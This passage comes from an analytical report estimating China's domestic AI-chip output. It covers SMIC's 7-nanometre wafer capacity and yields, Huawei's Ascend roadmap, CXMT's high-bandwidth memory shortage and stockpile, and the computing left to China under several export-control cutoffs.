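Every row has the same number of wafers, but the output varies by a factor of five. A capacity estimate without a yield is therefore of little use for working out how many chips China can make.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, in 2018, so SMIC is using a method that has worked commercially. Both companies used multipatterning on immersion machines. Self-aligned multipatterning turns each printed line into two finer ones, and doing it twice makes four. Intel relied on the same technique for its 10-nanometre process, which arrived years late, partly because of low yields.

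SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise density by only 20%, to about 137 million, which is roughly the density of the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020.

Halving transistor density cuts the number of working chips per wafer by more than half. A chip that occupies 400 square millimetres on TSMC's N3P process would occupy about 793 square millimetres on SMIC's N+3. If both factories had 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would yield 51 working chips of the smaller size or about eight of the larger. TSMC's defect density is presumably lower, which would widen the gap.

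Multipatterning also takes more time. The earlier estimate of 120 lithography passes per wafer included 48 for a dozen critical layers. If EUV could print each of those layers in one exposure, the wafer would need 84 passes. If each pass takes a day, including coating, etching and cleaning, the 36 extra passes keep a wafer in the factory for more than a month longer. A factory with enough machines can still finish as many wafers each month, but its engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has improved the yield.

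Extra passes also add defects. If all 120 passes contributed equally to the 0.26 defects per square centimetre, cutting them to 84 would lower the density to 0.18 and raise the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die from 35% to 48%. This estimate is rough, because EUV causes defects of its own and the critical passes probably cause more defects than the simple ones.

Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade.

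### How many advanced wafers SMIC can start

The best-known capacity estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call the estimate conservative.

If 60,000 wafers a month is a year-end figure, like the one for 2025, using it to estimate SMIC's 2026 chip output would overstate the total by about 30%. The wafers that become 2026's chips are started over a period centered on late January 2026, when SMIC was starting only about 46,000 a month, assuming capacity grows steadily.

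The number of lithography machines doesn't rule out the estimate. If one immersion machine can support 1,000 advanced wafers a month, as calculated earlier, 80,000 a month would take about 80 machines, and China has an estimated 298 of the better models. But SMIC may not own enough of these machines, or have enough etching and inspection tools to go with them.

Another way to check is to work backwards from finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 1.07 million are 950s and 430,000 are 910Cs. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the 950s need about 4,400 wafers a month. The 910Cs would need another 6,300 if SMIC made all their dies. Together they would need about 10,700 wafers a month, which is less than a quarter of 46,000.

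This supports Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC's wafer supply no longer limits Ascend production. They say Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month and is instead short of high-bandwidth memory. They also write that 20,000 wafers could produce millions of Ascend dies per month, which is impossible for the 910C. Only about 80 of its dies fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million, including defective ones, and a realistic output would be millions a year.

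Jeffrey Kessler of the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave Congress a much lower estimate in June 2025, saying that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues reject that number and count 805,000 shipped. Part of the difference could come from chips with foreign dies, which Kessler may have left out.

Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said China's advanced factories can't meet demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate. If Huawei sells 50 million phones a year with processors like the one in Epoch AI's example, those processors need about 13,000 wafers a month. Adding the Ascends brings the total to about 24,000, roughly half of what SMIC would have under SemiAnalysis's estimate.

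SMIC may have less working capacity than SemiAnalysis thinks, or its yields on large dies may be lower than 18% or 35%. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the same 1.5 million Ascends would need about 42,000 wafers a month, almost all of SMIC's capacity. Yu may also have been comparing capacity with customer demand, which far exceeds what Huawei can supply at present. His remark is a good reason to treat 60,000 as the top of a range, even though SemiAnalysis calls its numbers conservative.

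### Who gets the wafers

SMIC has given only a small share of its advanced wafers to AI chips, because small phone dies have better yields and make more business sense. Beijing could change this allocation. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make phone processors, since TSMC can make them for other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo. But if a cutoff also barred those companies from using TSMC, they would compete for SMIC's wafers.

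AI systems need chips other than the AI processor. Huawei has developed 11 kinds of chip for its large systems, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and data-centre processors. If so, SMIC would have to take over that work after a stricter cutoff, leaving fewer wafers for Ascend processors.

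Other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, also want wafers. Which company gets a wafer makes little difference to China's security, as long as the wafer is made into useful AI chips. But an analyst who counts only Huawei's output will underestimate the national total. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI computing at about 80%, which makes the total about a quarter higher than Huawei's output.

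Huawei is also building chip factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that it went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. There is little public sign of this so far, and Epoch AI still expects Huawei to rely on SMIC for its AI chips. Adding the factories' planned capacity to SMIC's would be premature until chips made in them are found in a product.

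### What the 910C teardown changes

To find out who made a chip, engineers open the package, photograph the dies under a microscope, and compare markings and transistor dimensions with those of known factories. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory, so analysts can't use 910C sales to work out how much SMIC was making.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, well above the 2 million that CSIS reported. They count 507,000 Ascend processors shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those processors contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies to make them.

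TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in those two years. SMIC certainly made some of them, but the shipment totals don't show how many. Dividing 2025 shipments by SMIC's wafer starts doesn't give SMIC's yield, because those shipments include chips made with TSMC dies.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. Liang (2026) reported in late August that the 910C had sold out, in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. The timing is consistent with the dies running out, although strong demand or a lack of memory could also explain the sellout.

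The 950 is a better test of self-sufficiency because Huawei can no longer order dies from TSMC. If a teardown of several 950DTs found only SMIC dies and Chinese memory, that would be much stronger evidence than Huawei's market share.

### Huawei's roadmap and its shortage of chips

Huawei announced at its annual conference on 17 September 2026 that it was bringing part of its AI chip roadmap forward. The 960DT should be ready three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026).

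| Chip | Earlier plan | As of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Large-scale supply from the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Ascend 960DT | Fourth quarter of 2027 | First quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 2029 |

A chip that is "ready" may still be scarce for months. In his keynote, Huawei rotating chairman David Wang said that systems built on the 950 were already in large-scale commercial use. On the same day, Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, told journalists that the 950DT systems for training were still in testing, according to Huawei's summary of his answers in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Wang may have meant systems with the 950PR, the inference version, but Xu said supplies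 of that chip were not very big.

Huawei had also planned to connect 15,488 Ascend 960s in one unit, but the version it announced in September connects up to 4,096. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that these units can form clusters of up to 512,000 chips. Linking more chips makes a larger computer but does not increase the number of chips China has.

Xu said Huawei could not satisfy demand even within China and had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He said the number of companies that train models on the 950DT will depend more on supply than on persuasion. Huxiu also reports that he expects AI chip supply to meet demand worldwide in about 2029, and possibly later in China.

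The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. By the wafer calculation above, 160,000 chips would take only about 7,900 wafers, or roughly five days of SMIC's estimated starts. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right about capacity, something other than wafer supply must be limiting production of these chips.

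China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that the price of a 950DT card has risen 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and attributes the increase to the cost of memory. Cambricon has raised the price of its next chip by 20–30%.

### Chip-for-chip comparison with Nvidia

Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5 quadrillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. The ratio is closer to five in 8-bit arithmetic, the basis of H100-equivalents, because Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4-bit work. The B300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

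Part of the gap in 4-bit speed comes from the amount of silicon. The B300 has about twice the processor area of the 950 because it has two dies of about 850 square millimetres each, close to the maximum size a lithography machine can print. The remaining factor of roughly three comes from denser transistors, higher clock speeds, more power and a different design.

Epoch AI expected the 4-bit gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027, when Nvidia's Rubin would compete with Huawei's 950 for most of the year. But the 960DT is now due earlier. If it doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei says, the gap would be about nine times once it arrives, which is still wider than today's.

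The total speed of the new linked system gives a second check on the 960's speed. Its 4,096 chips reach 8 quintillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 1.95 quadrillion each, which is almost exactly the speed of an H100. Huawei would therefore match the arithmetic speed of a 2022 Nvidia chip in 2027. Epoch AI expects the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

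In RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Xu acknowledged that Huawei still trails Nvidia in individual chips and in the software and developers around them. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues that the effective gap is narrowing because Huawei is getting better at packaging and linking chips. He may be right about complete systems, but Huawei's systems need more chips and electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work.

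China's total computing does not necessarily double each time Huawei doubles the speed of a chip. The 950 and the 960 both use SMIC's N+3 process, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more of them. If the 960 needs twice as much silicon as the 950, the same wafers will make only half as many chips, or fewer if the dies are also larger. Although making chips faster this way doesn't increase the computing from each wafer, faster chips are easier to build into a training cluster, and they help if Huawei has spare wafers but not enough memory.

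Price comparisons depend on where the buyer is. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which gave the B300 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar. If the 950DT costs $37,000, that advantage grows to 6.3 times. But Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300. At the unofficial price mentioned earlier, a server with eight H200s costs more than 750,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, compared with about 500,000 yuan for the 950DT, excluding the server. A Chinese company may therefore have a good reason to choose the Ascend even without pressure from Beijing.

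### Stacking logic dies

Since SMIC can't make its transistors much smaller, Huawei plans to stack one logic die on top of another, a design it calls LogicFolding. The factory joins tiny copper pads on the two dies directly to each other. This method, called hybrid bonding, allows far more connections than the solder bumps in a stack of memory. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of crossing the whole die, which saves time and power.

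Huawei is trying stacked logic in phones first. It reports that its 2026 phone processor, part of which has two layers, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of chip footprint and uses 41% less power. Its first AI chip with stacked logic, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030, and it aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. A phone processor uses about 10 watts, while an AI processor uses hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through or around the upper one. Stacking also lowers yield if a factory bonds whole wafers before cutting them, because both dies in a stack have to work. With the yields calculated earlier, 49% of stacked phone processors would work (0.70 × 0.70), compared with 12% of stacks made from 400-square-millimetre dies and under 2% of those made from 800-square-millimetre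 dies. The factory can avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but it then has to place each die individually with great precision.

The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, and China can still import most of the bonding machines. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, though some of those machines may be for memory rather than processors. But export controls cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections, which Huawei would need to improve yields and stack more than two layers.

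Nvidia is expected to stack logic sooner, in its 2028 Feynman chips, and with much denser transistors. Epoch AI estimates that two layers would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as that year's unstacked Ascend.

Stacking could make each Ascend faster, but it would not get more transistors out of a wafer. A chip with two full layers uses twice the wafer area of a chip with one, and some stacks will fail during bonding. This will affect Huawei's phones first. If their folded processors need up to twice as much silicon, SMIC will have fewer wafers left for AI chips well before 2030.

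## Counting the high-bandwidth memory China can make

SMIC may have wafers to spare for AI processors, but each Ascend 950DT also needs four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very few of them. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to loosen its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This hints that HBM is the tighter constraint, though governments sometimes ask for what they expect to get, and chipmakers' shortages since then are better evidence.

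### What the memory does and how factories make it

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. Each time a chip writes another token (a word or part of a word), it has to read the weights it uses from memory. If those weights take up 80 gigabytes, a 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, needs 20 milliseconds to read them and can write 50 tokens a second for one user. A desktop computer reads its memory at roughly 0.1 terabytes a second, so each token would take 0.8 seconds, and the processor would be idle for nearly all of that time.

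HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and phones. The dies for HBM3, the generation CXMT first tried to mass-produce, are three or four times as large as ordinary ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. The factory etches deep, narrow holes into the dies and fills them with copper to form vertical connections. It then glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs. Finally, it cuts the wafer into dies, stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die and bonds them together, usually with tiny solder bumps.

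One cracked die or bad bond can ruin a stack. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work before stacking and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If every added die carries the same risk, the 70% estimate implies that each die has about a 96% chance of being added without ruining the stack. At that rate, 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive.

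### Six memory wafers for each processor wafer

At the yields assumed in the previous section, one SMIC wafer provides 51 good dies for the Ascend 950. Each chip uses two dies, and at two stacks of memory per die, the wafer's output needs 102 stacks. The table shows how many memory wafers that takes, assuming an HBM die measures 120 square millimetres, so that a wafer holds 528. Failures in final packaging destroy processors and memory together, so they don't change the ratio of memory wafers to SMIC wafers.

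| Type of stack and yield | Working stacks per memory wafer | Memory wafers per processor wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dies, CXMT's estimated yield | 16 | 6.3 |
| Twelve dies, CXMT's estimated yield | 9 | 11.3 |
| Eight dies, 70% overall yield | 46 | 2.2 |

Huawei needs about 4,400 processor wafers a month to make the 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. If all of those chips used HBM, they would need about 28,000 memory wafers a month. CXMT was starting production of about 5,000 a month at the end of 2025. Even if SMIC's yields are much worse than assumed, Huawei would run out of memory before it ran out of processors.

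### The stockpile

Chinese companies had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, and they used it to buy about 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, by Patel and colleagues' count, including 7 million in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chipmakers, so it had spare memory and a strong reason to sell it.

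This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how China's AI chip industry survives a cutoff. Each 910C uses eight of these stacks. If 80% of packages work, the 7 million stacks bought in those four weeks were enough for 700,000 working 910Cs, more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates how fast the stockpile shrank by assuming that 80% of it went to Huawei and subtracting what Huawei's chips used.

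| Item | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese companies | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at four each plus packaging losses | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at eight each plus packaging losses | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. At the rate Huawei used them in 2025, they would last less than six months, so Epoch AI models the stockpile as running out in 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 chips. That raises the total for 2026 to 430,000 chips.

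Nobody outside these companies has seen the inventory, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had only 1.5 million left at the start of 2026. But Huawei has little reason to save them for later. Most are 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. The 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so the old ones are useful mainly in the 910C. Huawei is probably running out of TSMC dies for that chip as well.

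Huawei's Ascend shipments rose by more than half in 2025, the first full year without legal imports of HBM, but a shortage of memory appears to have limited production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 of the chips that year, instead of 805,000, if memory had been freely available. They expected a far larger gap in 2026, when Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited memory but only about 300,000 with CXMT's.

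A stockpile delays a shortage, but it leads to independence only if domestic production catches up with use before the stock runs out. If a country has S stacks, uses U a year and makes P a year, the stock lasts S/(U − P) years. With no new supply, Huawei's 10.4 million stacks would have lasted about 1.7 years at its 2025 rate of 6.1 million a year. To continue at that rate, Huawei would have needed domestic factories making 6.1 million comparable stacks a year by the second half of 2026.

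### CXMT and XMC

CXMT, based in Hefei, is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. It began with technology licensed from Qimonda, a German memory company that went bankrupt in 2009, and with engineers hired from foreign competitors. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to start about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, nearly as many as Micron. Less than a tenth of those will be for HBM.

Multiplying widely used estimates of CXMT's monthly HBM wafer starts by 12 overstates its annual output. Epoch AI treats the estimates as year-end rates and accounts for the five-month lag between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. In its model, these two adjustments cut the number of Ascend chips Huawei can make with domestic HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The table's figures include the same adjustments and are based on steady growth within each year and 16 working stacks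 per wafer throughout.

| Year | HBM wafers a month at year-end | Wafers behind that year's AI chips | Working stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 106,000 | 1.7 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 385,000 | 6.2 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 726,000 | 11.6 million |

These stacks hold 24 gigabytes each, 50% more than those in the stockpile. CXMT's 2026 output would still hold only a fifth as much memory as the stockpile did, but its 2028 output would hold about a third more than the stockpile. If CXMT reached a yield of 70%, output would almost triple.

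Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It estimates that Huawei will have enough domestic HBM for about 240,000 950DT chips in 2026, all of them a 96-gigabyte version with eight-die stacks. The full 144-gigabyte version needs twelve-die stacks, which are harder for CXMT to make.

The other supplier in the model is XMC of Wuhan, which the flash-memory maker YMTC controls. XMC bought equipment to process about 3,000 HBM wafers a month and plans to use YMTC's experience with hybrid bonding. But it was still developing its vertical connections in January 2026, and it needs DRAM dies from another company. If those dies come from CXMT, adding XMC's output to CXMT's counts the same wafers twice. YMTC may eventually supply the dies itself. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*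 reports that half the capacity of YMTC's new plant will be for DRAM.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer, and a worldwide shortage has made that DRAM very profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, CXMT planned 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) of investment without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues project fast growth in HBM partly because they expect Beijing to push CXMT to make it.

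### What CXMT had achieved by December 2026

CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company ran into trouble and delayed this to the second half of the year. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make eight-die HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E, the next generation. At the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

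The most detailed news since then is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026). Two unnamed people said only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One said limited production would begin within two months. The memory's speed was also in doubt, because in tests it was closer to that of SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was selling HBM4 by July, which puts CXMT at least one generation behind.

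The August and October reports are compatible if the first batches were mostly samples. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* refers to "risk production", the industry's term for trial manufacturing before a process is ready, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

The news is harder to reconcile with the wafer estimates. If CXMT had increased its HBM wafer starts steadily through 2026, it would have been finishing more than 250,000 working stacks a month by late November. But Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The estimate of 1.7 million stacks for 2026 therefore looks too high, and so does Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips.

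Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, which makes China's output harder to count. CXMT could be making the memory to Huawei's design, in which case CXMT produces more HBM than it appears to. The stacks could also be foreign. A teardown of a 950DT could show who made them.

China doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory, wherever it comes from. Reuters reports that Chinese AI chipmakers have struggled to get the memory they need to raise output. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

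### The foreign machines behind Chinese HBM

CXMT prints its DRAM on ASML's immersion machines, as SMIC does its processors. CXMT's current process doesn't need EUV, and Micron made the next generation of DRAM without it, so lithography need not stop CXMT in the next few years. Making HBM also requires stacking machines, and most of those are foreign too. The table combines Epoch AI's review of stacking equipment with what Patel and colleagues report about solder bonding.

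| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Cover Lam, but not Tokyo Electron |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Gluing wafers to carriers | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Thinning wafers | Disco and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Limited |
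| Cutting out dies | Disco, Panasonic (Japan) | No |
| Bonding with solder bumps | Hanmi (South Korea) | Cover advanced machines |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi (Netherlands), EV Group, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspection | KLA and Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

The controls are strictest on the vertical connections, but Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading equipment for this step from Japanese companies. They consider the restriction on Hanmi's bonders less important, because older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost.

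Chinese toolmakers are working on replacements. Naura has etching, deposition and cleaning machines for HBM, and Maxwell has developed a hybrid bonder. As of January 2026, Tom's Hardware found no indication of how ready these machines were for mass production. Switching to them could also slow CXMT's progress on yield, since its engineers would be learning to make a new product on new machines.

### What tighter rules on CXMT would do

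In September 2025, Patel and colleagues complained that BIS had still not put CXMT on its list of restricted companies. CXMT had expected to be listed and bought years' worth of machines in 2024. But it had not yet installed the equipment to convert most of its DRAM lines to HBM, and Patel and colleagues argue that well-designed controls could greatly slow this conversion. The controls would also have to cover packaging companies, because CXMT could send its wafers to JCET and Tongfu, which are building their own capacity for vertical connections and stacking.

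The effect of a ban on new machines would take a long time to appear. Suppose CXMT reached 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and the ban then held it there. Because of the five-month lag, there would be 334,000 wafers for 2027's AI chips instead of 385,000, only 13% fewer. For 2028 there would be 360,000 instead of 726,000, about half as many. Stored machines would reduce the loss, while a ban on parts and servicing would increase it by cutting output from the lines already running.

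Other American measures against CXMT have less to do with its machines. The company is suing the Pentagon for designating it a Chinese military company (Wang 2026, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*). In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for barring CXMT from the American market (Seyfferth 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). Losing sales abroad would hurt CXMT's profits, but it could free wafers for HBM.

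### Ordinary memory in the Ascend 950PR

Huawei has avoided part of the shortage with the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, what seem to be memory modules are too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks they contain either a custom design or something like LPDDR, a phone memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities.

Using ordinary memory instead of HBM in the 950PR saves a lot of wafers. Huawei reportedly plans to make 750,000 of these chips in 2026, each with 128 gigabytes of memory. If CXMT gets three times as much ordinary memory as HBM from a wafer, they would need about 83,000 wafers, the number CXMT starts in roughly eight days. The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. Without it, Huawei would make 750,000 Ascends, slightly fewer than in 2025.

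The drawback is that the 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C. Running the 80-gigabyte model from the earlier example, it would generate 20 tokens a second for one user, compared with the 950DT's 50.

A chip uses its memory more efficiently when it serves many users at once, because it reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. Both versions of the 950 can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and each one-byte weight needs two operations per token. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 trillion bytes a second, so the chip has to work on 1,000/(4 × 2) = 125 tokens at a time to keep its processor busy. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 trillion, so it needs 1,000/(1.6 × 2), or about 313. A long prompt easily provides that many, so the 950PR can read prompts at nearly full speed. To write at full speed, it needs about 313 users at once,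 and it also has to keep reading stored data about each user's conversation, so in practice its processor will often be waiting for memory.

Training on existing text resembles reading a prompt, because the chip processes thousands of tokens together. Lower bandwidth does less harm there, although the chip also has to store and reload intermediate results. But developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and is rewarded for the good ones, and much of that work is writing. Patel and colleagues consider phone-type memory unsuitable for reinforcement learning and for serving leading models at scale. A developer with both chips could use 950DTs for the writing, but would then need HBM again.

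Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind. Sohail (2026) reports in *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* that CXMT is turning to customised 3D DRAM as another substitute for HBM. If the substitute works, it could reduce the need for restricted HBM equipment.

### Smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM still reaches China. Patel and colleagues allege that the companies CoAsia and Faraday supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, and that buyers could remove the memory. Wang and colleagues describe similar routes through foreign offices, partner companies and partly assembled modules.

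Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM was enough for about 150,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2025 and will be enough for 80,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026. Allowing for packaging losses, that is 24 million gigabytes in 2025 and 9.6 million in 2026. The 2026 amount is equivalent to 400,000 stacks of 24 gigabytes each.

Epoch AI calls these figures highly speculative. It took the two companies' published revenue, treated any revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted that amount into memory at $15 a gigabyte. But revenue can rise for reasons other than smuggling, especially when memory prices are soaring. The assumed price may also be too low, since Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would have bought a third as much memory.

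The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out every other route. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this route had closed after they exposed it and that the companies' revenue had returned to normal. If they are right, the two companies' accounts are of little use for estimating how much HBM smugglers brought into China in 2026.

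## Adding up the computing left under four kinds of cutoff

Memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish, so Epoch AI estimates the company's 2026 output from its sources of memory. For each source, Epoch AI works out which chip the memory fits and how many of those chips the memory could supply. The total is 1.5 million chips, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should make about 5.9 million chips this year, equal to about 23 million H100s.

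| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The rows add up to 870,000, about 1% below the published total. The gap probably comes from the 910C, which doesn't support the 8-bit format used for the other chips, so analysts have to compare its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

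The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. This is limited confirmation of the model, because its figure of 750,000 950PRs also comes from a report of Huawei's plans. Revenue is a more independent check. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips. If the 320,000 950DTs sold for the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumed, the other 1.18 million chips would average less than $5,000. That seems low, so Huawei may be making fewer chips than the model implies, or its revenue forecast may be out of date.

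The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the most doubtful part of the estimate, since CXMT had barely started making that memory by December.

### What each cutoff leaves

The table shows how much new computing Huawei could add in a year at its estimated 2026 rate. Each row except the third adds a cutoff to the ones above it. Without a chip industry, China would add nothing in any of these cases, so the figures are also Huawei's whole contribution.

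| What stops | New H100-equivalents a year | With no chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Finished foreign chips | 880,000 | 0 |
| Stockpiled and smuggled memory too | about 500,000 | 0 |
| The same, counting only chips with Chinese HBM | about 120,000 | 0 |
| Foreign machines and servicing too | 425,000–475,000 in the first year, then falling | 0 |

A cutoff of finished foreign chips would not reduce Huawei's output, but China would lose the chips it imports. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers alone brought in chips with the computing power of 312,000 H100s in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 480,000.

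Foreign governments cannot take back memory that Huawei has already stockpiled, so that supply will last until Huawei uses it up. Epoch AI expects that to happen in 2026, so the figure of 500,000 roughly describes Huawei's position in 2027 if smuggling also ended and nothing else changed. Huawei would stop producing the 910C, and about three-quarters of the remaining computing would be in 950PRs, which have slower memory.

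The figure of 120,000 leaves out the 950PRs and is the better one for work that needs fast memory. It doesn't represent a further cutoff, because CXMT could keep selling Huawei ordinary memory.

If foreign machines and servicing stopped as well, output would fall as the installed machines wore out. The next table applies the loss rates of 10% and 30% a year from the lithography calculation, on the assumption that chip output falls in proportion to the average number of machines working in each year.

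| Chips counted and annual loss of machines | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips with Chinese memory, 10% | 475,000 | 428,000 | 385,000 |
| All chips with Chinese memory, 30% | 425,000 | 298,000 | 208,000 |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM, 10% | 114,000 | 103,000 | 92,000 |
| Only chips with Chinese HBM, 30% | 102,000 | 71,000 | 50,000 |

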